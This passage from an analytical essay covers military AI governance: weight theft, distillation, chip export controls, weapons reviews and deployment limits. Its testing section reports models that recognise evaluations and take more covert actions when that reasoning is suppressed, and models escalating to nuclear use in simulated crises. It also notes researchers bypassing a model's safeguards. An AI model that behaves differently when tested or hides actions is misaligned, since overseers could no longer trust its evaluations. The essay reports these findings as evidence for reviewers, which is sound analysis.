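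If the developer keeps the weights private, an army or its intelligence service can try to steal them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of about one terabyte. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, is roughly that large. The time *t* needed to copy such a file is

*t* = 8 × *N* × *b* / *r*

where *b* is the number of bytes per parameter, *r* is the speed of the link in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. For a trillion parameters and a 10-gigabit link, *t* is 8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰, which is 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes. A one-gigabit office connection takes about two and a quarter hours. Thieves who round each weight to half a byte halve the time and usually lose little of the model's ability.

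The formula also suggests limiting traffic as a defence. If a company caps all traffic leaving its weight servers at 10 megabits a second, the theft takes more than nine days, long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025. But a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, counted 38 distinct ways to attack the security of weights, including bribing an employee. The best-known loss so far was a leak that took no great skill. In February 2023, Meta gave the first Llama models, with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who had applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the files for anyone to download.

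Distillation is a way to imitate a model without obtaining its file. A developer sends a large number of questions to someone else's model, collects the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month, and Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model.

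These campaigns can't have replaced ordinary training. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain 16 billion, while developers train leading models on well over ten trillion. The copier must already have a capable model, and gains particular skills from the better one, such as writing software. The laboratories accused companies, and their complaints contain no evidence that an army sent the queries. But all three companies in Anthropic's complaint publish model weights, so any armed force that downloaded them may have whatever the companies gained from Claude. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some American officials have suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation. Those might keep Americans from using the models, but China would still have them.

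An army can also leave both the model and the chips where they are and use them over a network. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's most advanced chips in a data centre in Indonesia. This was legal at the time because the chips never went to China. INF Tech said it did no military work, which an outsider would have had trouble checking. Remote access is the weakest form of acquisition, since the owner of the data centre can end it at any time. An army would be unwise to depend on it for a weapon, but could use it to train a model and then download the model as a file.

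### What an army still has to obtain physically

A copied model still needs chips to run. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each, and a small country or a rich armed group can afford such a server. Training a model takes far more chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, would occupy about 29,000 chips for a hundred days. A licensing office therefore has some hope of limiting who trains large models, but very little of limiting who runs one copy. The number of chips also matters for an army that wants to run thousands of copies at once to go through all its drone footage every day.

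Much military AI needs only small, widely sold computers. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service examined the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for targets with AI, and reported that it carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots and cameras. Western governments had banned such exports to Russia since 2022, but hobbyists and factories around the world buy these modules, which are small enough to fit in a coat pocket.

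Electricity is hard to move and easy to see, but it is not an attractive target for regulators because the countries that matter most are not short of it. China generates more than twice as much as the United States. Supply may limit what a smaller state can train, but no agreement licenses power stations to control AI training.

Skilled people are scarcer than power, and governments try to control what those people pass on. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California can count as an export to the engineer's country. In October 2022 the United States forbade its citizens and residents to help make advanced chips in China without a licence, and some of them stopped work there within days. Such rules slow the spread of knowledge, but an engineer who has already learned how to train a model can't give that knowledge back.

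The owner of battlefield data can copy it like any other file, but an army that has none cannot easily produce it. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. A foreign developer could download a better object detector than Ukraine's and still lack the footage to train it to recognize Russian vehicles under nets in winter. Such data also goes out of date, so armies want to keep training their systems on new footage.

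Acquisition rules can also cover the weapons themselves. A model that steers a missile is useless without the missile, and licensing and tracking physical weapons still works as it did before. But it works best for large, expensive weapons. Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024, mostly small ones made largely from commercial parts, and most of their motors and cameras were sold without arms licences.

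### The American rules on chips

Governments have concentrated on advanced chips more than anything else on that list. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, a Taiwanese company makes them, and each one has to be physically shipped. The United States began restricting sales to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules repeatedly since. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles the licensing.

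In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules for exporting the H200 and its equivalents to China. Officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming that they will refuse it. To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do in a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 15,832. Its bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it is below both limits, which Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds.

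The seller must also meet conditions:

- shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment before it leaves;
- the sale must comply with existing controls on military users and uses;
- the buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

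The laboratory can measure a chip's speed but cannot test the buyer's intentions. A data centre can use the same chips to answer shoppers' questions and to train a model to spot tanks, so the condition on military use depends on the buyer's promise, much as an end-user certificate does. The promise about a missile concerns where it goes, which an inspector can check, but the promise about an H200 also covers what the chip computes after it arrives. Some engineers want the chips themselves to help verify compliance.

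Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. American caution doesn't seem to have been the only reason, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Kessler pressing staff to approve sales faster. China was also holding back. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing had approved the first deliveries, to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. The United States allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, and by then Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the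 domestic market. A buyer that wants its own industry to grow may itself refuse some of the imports that an exporter would want to block.

On 19 November a new US rule tightened control of remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had reminded exporters in May that they need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies put the chips, but Chinese customers could still rent chips that somebody else owned. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw a "higher-than-normal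 risk" of diversion, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to bring controls on remote use into line with those on shipment. This is a considerable change for an acquisition rule, because the licence used to depend on a shipment crossing a border. Under the November rule it can depend on who logs in, and the owner of a data centre in Johor has to identify a customer's parent company.

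### Smuggling and the effect of the chip controls

Chips are small for their price, and smugglers take advantage of this. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case in which a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Its members replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Little was known about the total scale of smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure.

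A newer estimate is much higher. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If an H200 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is roughly a million chips. That would be enough for more than thirty simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. If the estimate is even roughly right, the controls have not prevented China from getting enough chips to train a very large model.

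American export controls may still have limited how many advanced models Chinese companies can train and how many people can use them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls restrict Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that developers have adapted by making their algorithms more efficient. DeepSeek is the usual example. Its V3 model of December 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train on the H800, a chip Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the first American rules, and came close to the best American models of the time. Opponents of the controls writing in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, go further and call it a fallacy that denying China chips keeps the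 United States ahead.

Neither side can observe what Chinese laboratories would have built with unlimited chips. The shortage and the efficiency are both real, and they are compatible because a company that gets more out of each chip would also get more out of extra chips. The reaction to the November rule supports the view that supply still matters. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, as AIAIAI.FYI reports. Companies would not delay or cancel so much business over a rule they could ignore. SemiAnalysis also thinks that Chinese laboratories may now train their models at home and run them abroad, which would weaken the rule but not make it useless.

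The evidence is thinner still for military purposes, because all these estimates concern companies that build general models for the public. An army that wants a detector for armoured vehicles needs a few dozen chips at most, and a country that has smuggled in even 10,000 can spare them. The controls would have more effect on an army that wanted its own large model, or enough computing to analyse everything its sensors record. China's army would probably be the last buyer in the country to run short of chips, because the government can decide who gets the ones that arrive.

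### Controls on the models themselves

The United States has also tried to control model weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes. Models with published weights were exempt because their weights could already be copied freely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. The rule was never tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

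Thirteen months later the same administration used export controls against two particular models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then got round some of Fable's safeguards and had it identify flaws in software. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered its own foreign employees. The company could not tell its users' nationalities, so it shut both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known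 American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

As acquisition control, the order was remarkably fast, since no government could recover two hundred missiles from their buyers in an evening. The order worked because Anthropic had always kept control of the weights and given customers access only to the models. It would not have worked on a model whose weights were already public. It was also very blunt, since it cut off American companies that were using the models to repair their own software.

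Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable four days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company had tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if a Chinese model could do the same thing, cutting foreigners off from an American one denied them very little. The essay *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) gives this as the reason the controls were so hard to sustain.

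The case had a longer-lasting effect on companies at home. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for early government access to new models and expressly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. After the action against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and waited until July for approval to sell it widely. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), Adam Conner concludes that the system is voluntary in name only. By October the government had not published the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

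An ally's defence ministry that wants to buy an American model can't look up the rule that would decide the sale, because the rule is secret. For the H200, the ministry and the seller can both read the thresholds and work out how they apply. Other states can't follow or copy a secret standard either, so it falls outside even the informal part of Held's definition until governments share it with one another.

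### Whether control denies or delays

Chip controls and high costs leave some states and groups with no prospect of training a large model for as long as the controls hold. They can still download someone else's model and run it on one server. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. An army that only wants to use a good general model is therefore delayed by about three months, whether it belongs to an ally or an enemy of the country that imposed the controls.

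The controls slow China's AI development and limit its scale. Chinese companies train large models with legal, smuggled, rented and domestic chips, and each American rule has made one of these sources harder to use for a time. Russia depends much more than China on foreign chips and has far fewer large data centres, yet its drones still carry banned modules. Neither the Arms Trade Treaty nor the American rules limit what the states that make the chips and models acquire for themselves.

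Acquisition controls have almost no effect on small learned systems. An army can build a tank-spotting system on ordinary hardware in an afternoon by training a published detector on some pictures, and a rule strict enough to stop that would have to cover most of the world's computers. The army is limited by its supply of drones and recent footage, and an exporter can refuse to provide either.

Delaying the spread of a system is useful if someone uses the time. Anthropic kept Mythos to a small circle so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had an equal tool, and a three-month lead is useful for that. An army with three months' warning of a better targeting model could buy more decoys, but it is less clear what else it could do. Under New START, each side could watch for missiles being loaded and so see when the delay was ending. A government that has lost a set of model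 weights may not find out until the model appears in the field, so those who design acquisition controls have to assume that some of the people they meant to exclude already have a copy.

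## Weapons reviews: approving behaviour that was learned

An export licence determines who may have a weapon. A government is supposed to determine separately, in a weapons review, whether the new owner could lawfully use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires the protocol's more than 170 parties, including Russia, China and Ukraine, to carry out these reviews. The United States, Israel and India have not joined the protocol, though the United States has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since 1974.

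### What a review asks

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether international law would prohibit the employment of it "in some or all circumstances". Acquisition therefore triggers a review of use, and lawyers have to predict how a weapon will behave in a battle that may be ten years away.

Reviewers usually begin with outright bans, such as those on poison gas and on lasers designed to blind. If no ban applies, they ask whether the weapon causes suffering that serves no military purpose. Next they ask whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that soldiers cannot aim it at a military target or cannot limit its effects. They also consider severe and lasting damage to the environment. Throughout, they assess the weapon as the state expects to use it and need not imagine every way a soldier might misuse it.

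The method works well for simple weapons. In 1990, US Army lawyers wrote an opinion on a sniper's bullet with a small opening at its tip, which looked like the expanding bullets that an 1899 declaration prohibits. They approved it because they found that the opening was a by-product of manufacture, that it made the bullet more accurate, and that the bullet did not flatten in the body the way a hunting round does. Anyone could test the bullet by firing it into gelatine, and later bullets from the factory would behave the same way.

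Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state. In the United States, lawyers from the military service seeking the weapon review it. Sweden has a standing committee that includes doctors and engineers as well as lawyers. Some reviewers can stop a purchase, while others only advise the minister who makes it. Only about twenty states have indicated that they run a regular procedure. Others may review weapons informally or trust that the seller has done so, although the buyer also has a duty to review them.

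The 1990 opinion is unusual because it is public. Article 36 does not require states to publish their findings, and a thorough review describes a weapon's weaknesses, which an enemy could exploit. Manufacturers treat test data as trade secrets, and a government may fear that a doubtful opinion will later be cited in court. Without published reviews, states cannot compare their standards, and nobody knows how often a review has stopped a weapon.

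*New types of weapons need new forms of governance*, an opinion piece on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), judges weapons reviews poorly adapted to fast-changing systems that do not fit the usual weapon categories, though not obsolete. It suggests adding networks of officials, companies and campaigners. One of its models is the Financial Action Task Force, whose members assess one another's rules on money laundering. The comparison is weakest on secrecy, because a defence ministry that shows foreign assessors where its target recognition fails reveals a weakness an enemy could exploit, while a finance ministry can share its banking rules without that risk.

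### The American directive on autonomy

The United States has the most detailed public procedure for autonomous weapon systems, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The document, usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks and found that it did not radically change the older policy.

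Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon system twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development begins. Working mostly from plans, they verify that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon will break off an attack or request operator input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. A preliminary legal review must also be complete.

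The second approval comes before fielding, so it controls deployment, whereas the first controls acquisition. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research among the approving officials. By then, testers must already have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to fool it. The service must have trained its operators and set up monitoring, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

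Several kinds of weapon skip both approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles, or uncrewed craft by attacking objects and not people, under an operator's supervision;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as a jammer does.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a stand-alone decision-support system. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals if there is an urgent military need.

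Nothing in the directive requires a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the 2012 version, noting that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The 2023 version still defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention after activation, and sets out how to get one approved. In June 2026 a department official told reporters that the directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That statement misdescribes the directive, though it may be accurate about American practice.

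The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*), so the deadline fell in early September. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon whether so short a deadline left time to analyse the risks. He worried that an enemy might trick hastily fielded systems into causing an incident that made American forces lose access to foreign bases. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. No later version is confirmed, so the 2023 text is the one to use.

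A Senate bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. NOTUS reports that Republican senator Mike Rounds expects any policy on this technology to be out of date six months after it is written. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, replies that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. The text partly supports Horowitz, since it hardly mentions particular techniques. But the officials who apply it still face the difficulty of deciding what counts as enough evidence about a learned system.

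### The same software in a desert and in a town

Poison gas is illegal wherever an army releases it, but the legality of a target detector depends much more on where the army points it, even if its error rates are the same everywhere.

Suppose a detector recognises 95 of every 100 tanks and mistakes 1 of every 100 other vehicles for a tank. The share of its reports that are correct is

*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

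where *s* is the share of tanks it recognises, *f* is the share of other vehicles it mistakes for tanks, and *p* is the share of all vehicles present that really are tanks. In a desert with 50 tanks and 50 lorries, *p* is 0.5 and 99 per cent of the reports are correct. In a town with 10 tanks among 5,000 cars and vans, the detector will find nine or ten of the tanks and also report about 50 civilian vehicles. Only 16 per cent of its reports are correct.

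A reviewer who asks whether this software can tell a military target from a civilian one gets a different answer in each place. In the town, a weapon that attacked everything the software reported would hit five civilian vehicles for every tank, even though the software makes mistakes at exactly the rate its developers measured.

Reviewers also have less documentation to work from than they are used to. Engineers can give them a specification for a missile's guidance system, and they can check the design against it part by part. Nobody wrote the rules that a learned system follows, so the closest thing to a specification is the training data, which shows what the developers collected but not what the system learned from it.

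Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes many AI-enabled weapons as black boxes that adapt in real time and respond to countless features of their surroundings. The claim about adapting is too strong for many systems, because a detector with fixed weights does not learn during a flight. The rest of the description still applies to such a detector, since any feature of a picture can affect its output.

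### Three thousand trials without a failure

With no specification to read, the reviewer depends on tests, and statistics sets a floor on how many. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without failing is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Suppose a defence ministry wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. It then needs enough trials that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

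0.999*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Under the statistical rule of three, *n* trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The ministry therefore needs about 3,000 clean trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show one below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the first requirement to about 4,700 trials.

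No army fires 3,000 missiles to test a missile, but pictures cost far less, and a computer can run a detector on 3,000 of them in minutes. Getting 3,000 independent pictures is harder. Suppose the testers fly 30 sorties and take 100 pictures on each. Pictures from one sortie show the same tanks in the same light, so if the detector gets one right, it will probably get the next one right too. A common correction divides the number of pictures by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of pictures per sortie and *ρ* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely results from the same sortie agree. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 3,000 pictures are worth about 59 independent ones, and a perfect score on them shows a failure rate below roughly 1 in 20.

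Even 3,000 independent trials support a conclusion only about conditions like those of the trials. If the ministry wants the same assurance for every combination of four seasons, five kinds of terrain and three kinds of camouflage, it needs 180,000 trials across 60 combinations. It can simulate many of them, but then it has to show that the simulator represents conditions such as snow accurately.

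The review also has to decide whether an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough. A system that classifies 10,000 objects a day at that rate makes ten mistakes a day. Their seriousness depends on whether an officer reads the system's reports first or a weapon acts on them directly.

The White House memorandum orders standard methods for testing national security AI, and a test range if Congress pays for one. Both would help testers handle the large number of trials. But the memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside a system's intended operating conditions. Testers can try some of those circumstances, but they cannot draw a representative sample because nobody has a complete list of them.

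### What happens outside the tested conditions

Image-recognition software often does much worse on images unlike those it was trained on. In 2025, Sara Al-Emadi and colleagues tested object detectors on satellite images from climate zones, floods and hurricanes that were not in the detectors' training data, and accuracy generally fell. Military figures are scarcer. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's best-known system for finding objects in drone and satellite images, did so about 60 per cent of the time, and around 30 per cent in snow.

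The software may give no sign that anything is wrong. In 2021, an American general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental program that had learned to find a missile in pictures taken at a slant. When the air force gave it pictures taken from nearly overhead, it was right about a quarter of the time. Its confidence score stayed at about 90 per cent, so operators who relied on that score would have had no reason to switch it off.

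Both systems have surely improved since, and developers can fix the failures they know about by adding snow and overhead pictures to the training data. But the enemy has every reason to look for conditions that the data doesn't cover.

Language models, which armies use for analysis and planning, add a further problem because some can tell a test from real work. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, were tests and which were ordinary use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92.

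This matters because models can behave differently when they are being tested. In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and it took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed that reasoning. Some of the improvement therefore depended on the model's reasoning about being tested. A reviewer who saw only the 0.4 per cent figure would have approved a model that behaved slightly differently once the army used it.

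An image detector cannot detect that it is being tested, so this evidence does not apply to it directly. It can still fail in a similar way if all the targets on a test range share a feature, such as fresh paint, that enemy tanks lack.

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, reported in February 2026 on 21 simulated nuclear crises between language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing national leaders and chose their moves from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, and no model ever surrendered. The results, which made headlines, come from a game Payne designed himself. No government is known to have given a model authority to make such decisions, and the companies have since replaced all three models.

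The result about deadlines is more useful to a reviewer. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost all of them. In games with an announced final turn, it escalated sharply and won three-quarters. Reviewers who tested it only without a deadline would have recorded it as a cautious adviser, but real crises often have deadlines. Payne found this by varying one feature of the game, and nobody knows how many other features would have made as much difference.

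### Approval for stated conditions only

Defenders of the existing system can reply that reviewers have always coped with uncertainty in how weapons behave. Artillery shells scatter, and fuses fail. Because Article 36 covers weapons prohibited in "some or all circumstances", a review can find a weapon lawful for some uses and unlawful for others, as is true of many weapons. Incendiary bombs, for example, are lawful against some targets, but states that have accepted the treaty on them may not drop them from aircraft on a military target among civilians. Autonomy is not new to armed forces either. Just Security points out that the Israeli Harpy, which finds and attacks enemy radars by itself, dates from the early 1990s and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

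A reviewer who has good results from the desert and none from towns can approve the detector only for daylight use against armoured vehicles in open country, without snow, by operators who have completed a specified course. Conditional approval is a good answer to the claim that Article 36 cannot handle learned systems at all. It allows use in the desert without allowing it in towns, and it keeps the number of trials manageable, because testers need 3,000 for each approved condition and none for the rest.

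Testing works only if the test conditions match those of the battlefield, and experience with older weapons gives some reason to doubt that they do. The M85, an Israeli-made submunition, was supposed to have a failure rate of about 1 per cent. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Norwegian People's Aid and its partners examined strike sites and put the true rate at around 10 per cent. The M85 is a small mechanical device with a fuse that engineers fully understood, and there are more ways to make an error that large when testing a learned system.

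Directive 3000.09 already makes approval conditional. Each approval covers particular algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures, and a large enough departure from these requires a new approval. The directive also requires commanders to use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval. The table lists some of the directive's requirements and who must meet them.

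| What the approval assumes | Stage at which it has to hold | Who has to see to it |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon breaks off, or asks its operator, if it cannot keep to the intended time and area | Use | Engineers, who build this in during development |
| Operators have trained on the weapon and know its limits | Deployment | The service that fields it |
| Somebody watches for changes in surroundings, input data and use | Deployment and use | The service, with the department's testing offices |
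| Missions, places and targets are those that the officials approved | Use | The commander in the field |
| The enemy's countermeasures are those that the testers expected | Use | Nobody on the American side |

None of these requirements applies only to acquisition, although the weapon cannot be lawfully acquired under the directive without a plan for meeting most of them. The approval consists of rules for deployment and use that officials write in advance. If a commander ignores those rules, even a careful review cannot be used to assess the attack that follows. The commander still has a separate duty to foresee the effects of each attack, and needs the review's findings to do so.

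The last row, expected countermeasures, is the hardest because commanders can't check a forecast for them as they can for weather. Officials might approve a detector on the assumption that enemy tanks wear ordinary camouflage nets. If the enemy starts covering its tanks with sheets of metal, the approval in effect ends without the commander knowing.

Monitoring is supposed to catch such changes, and the directive makes it a condition of fielding. Practice in the department looks uneven. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, records 378 uses of AI across the department. The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system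 in service, and six had identified risks in operating it. The office that teaches the department its own guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

The survey covered only ten projects, several of them at an early stage and some of them not weapons, so it does not show that anyone has broken the directive. It does suggest that writing conditions is easier than finding the staff to carry them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and a department run on that view will probably not delay a weapon just because it lacks a monitoring team.

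Some conditions are also hard to interpret. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has picked, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at such a formation twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not specify whether the swarm may then hunt for them one at a time. If it may, the swarm would be selecting targets much as an autonomous weapon does, even though nobody has reviewed it as one.

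The exemptions also make acquisition depend on use. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Used that way, the Altius counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval. If the army let the same drone choose its own targets, the three officials would have to approve it twice. The approvals required at purchase therefore depend on how the army promises to use the weapon, and the directive has to forbid commanders to change how they use an exempt weapon without getting the approvals that were waived.

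A missile's approval also comes with conditions, such as a minimum distance from friendly troops. These are few, mostly physical, and listed in the manual supplied with the missile. The file containing a learned system can be copied without the document that lists its conditions. An army that copies an ally's detector or downloads an open-weight model gets the weights without the test results needed to judge where the system is reliable. If the army has a reviewer, they have to start the review again, usually without the training data.

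## Deployment: limiting systems that keep being updated

A conditional approval is useful only while the weapon in the field is still the one the reviewers examined, and a rule on deployment also depends on the weapon staying the same. Suppose a treaty lets an army keep 200 remotely piloted drones near a border but no autonomous ones. For this limit to work, each drone has to stay remotely piloted, and the other government has to be able to notice if more drones arrive or the existing ones change. Missiles meet both requirements fairly well, because an army needs a workshop to change a missile's warhead and a lorry to move it.

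### The same drone after an update

A pilot might fly a small drone by radio. The drone sends video to the pilot's screen, and its software draws boxes around objects that look like vehicles. The pilot taps one of the boxes. A tracking program follows that object from frame to frame and steers towards it, so the drone still reaches it if the enemy jams the radio over the last kilometre. Because the pilot selected the target, the drone is classed as semi-autonomous under American rules.

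This drone already has everything it needs to select targets itself. An update only has to replace "wait for the pilot's tap" with "take the box with the highest score, if the score is above 0.9". The camera, motors and explosive would stay the same, so a photograph would not reveal the change. The army could send the update to all 200 drones overnight and reverse it before an inspection.

A gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a base already picks its own targets. It counts as defensive because of its settings, including which kinds of object it may fire at and at what range. If someone adds lorries on a nearby road to its permitted targets, it becomes an ordinary autonomous weapon.

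The United States and Russia have already had a similar dispute, over American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland. The sites fire interceptors from the Mk 41, a launcher that American warships also use for Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia complained that the sites broke the INF Treaty, which banned land-based launchers for such missiles. The State Department replied that the sites lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk. That may well have been true, but Russia could not check the software from outside. In August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 on land.

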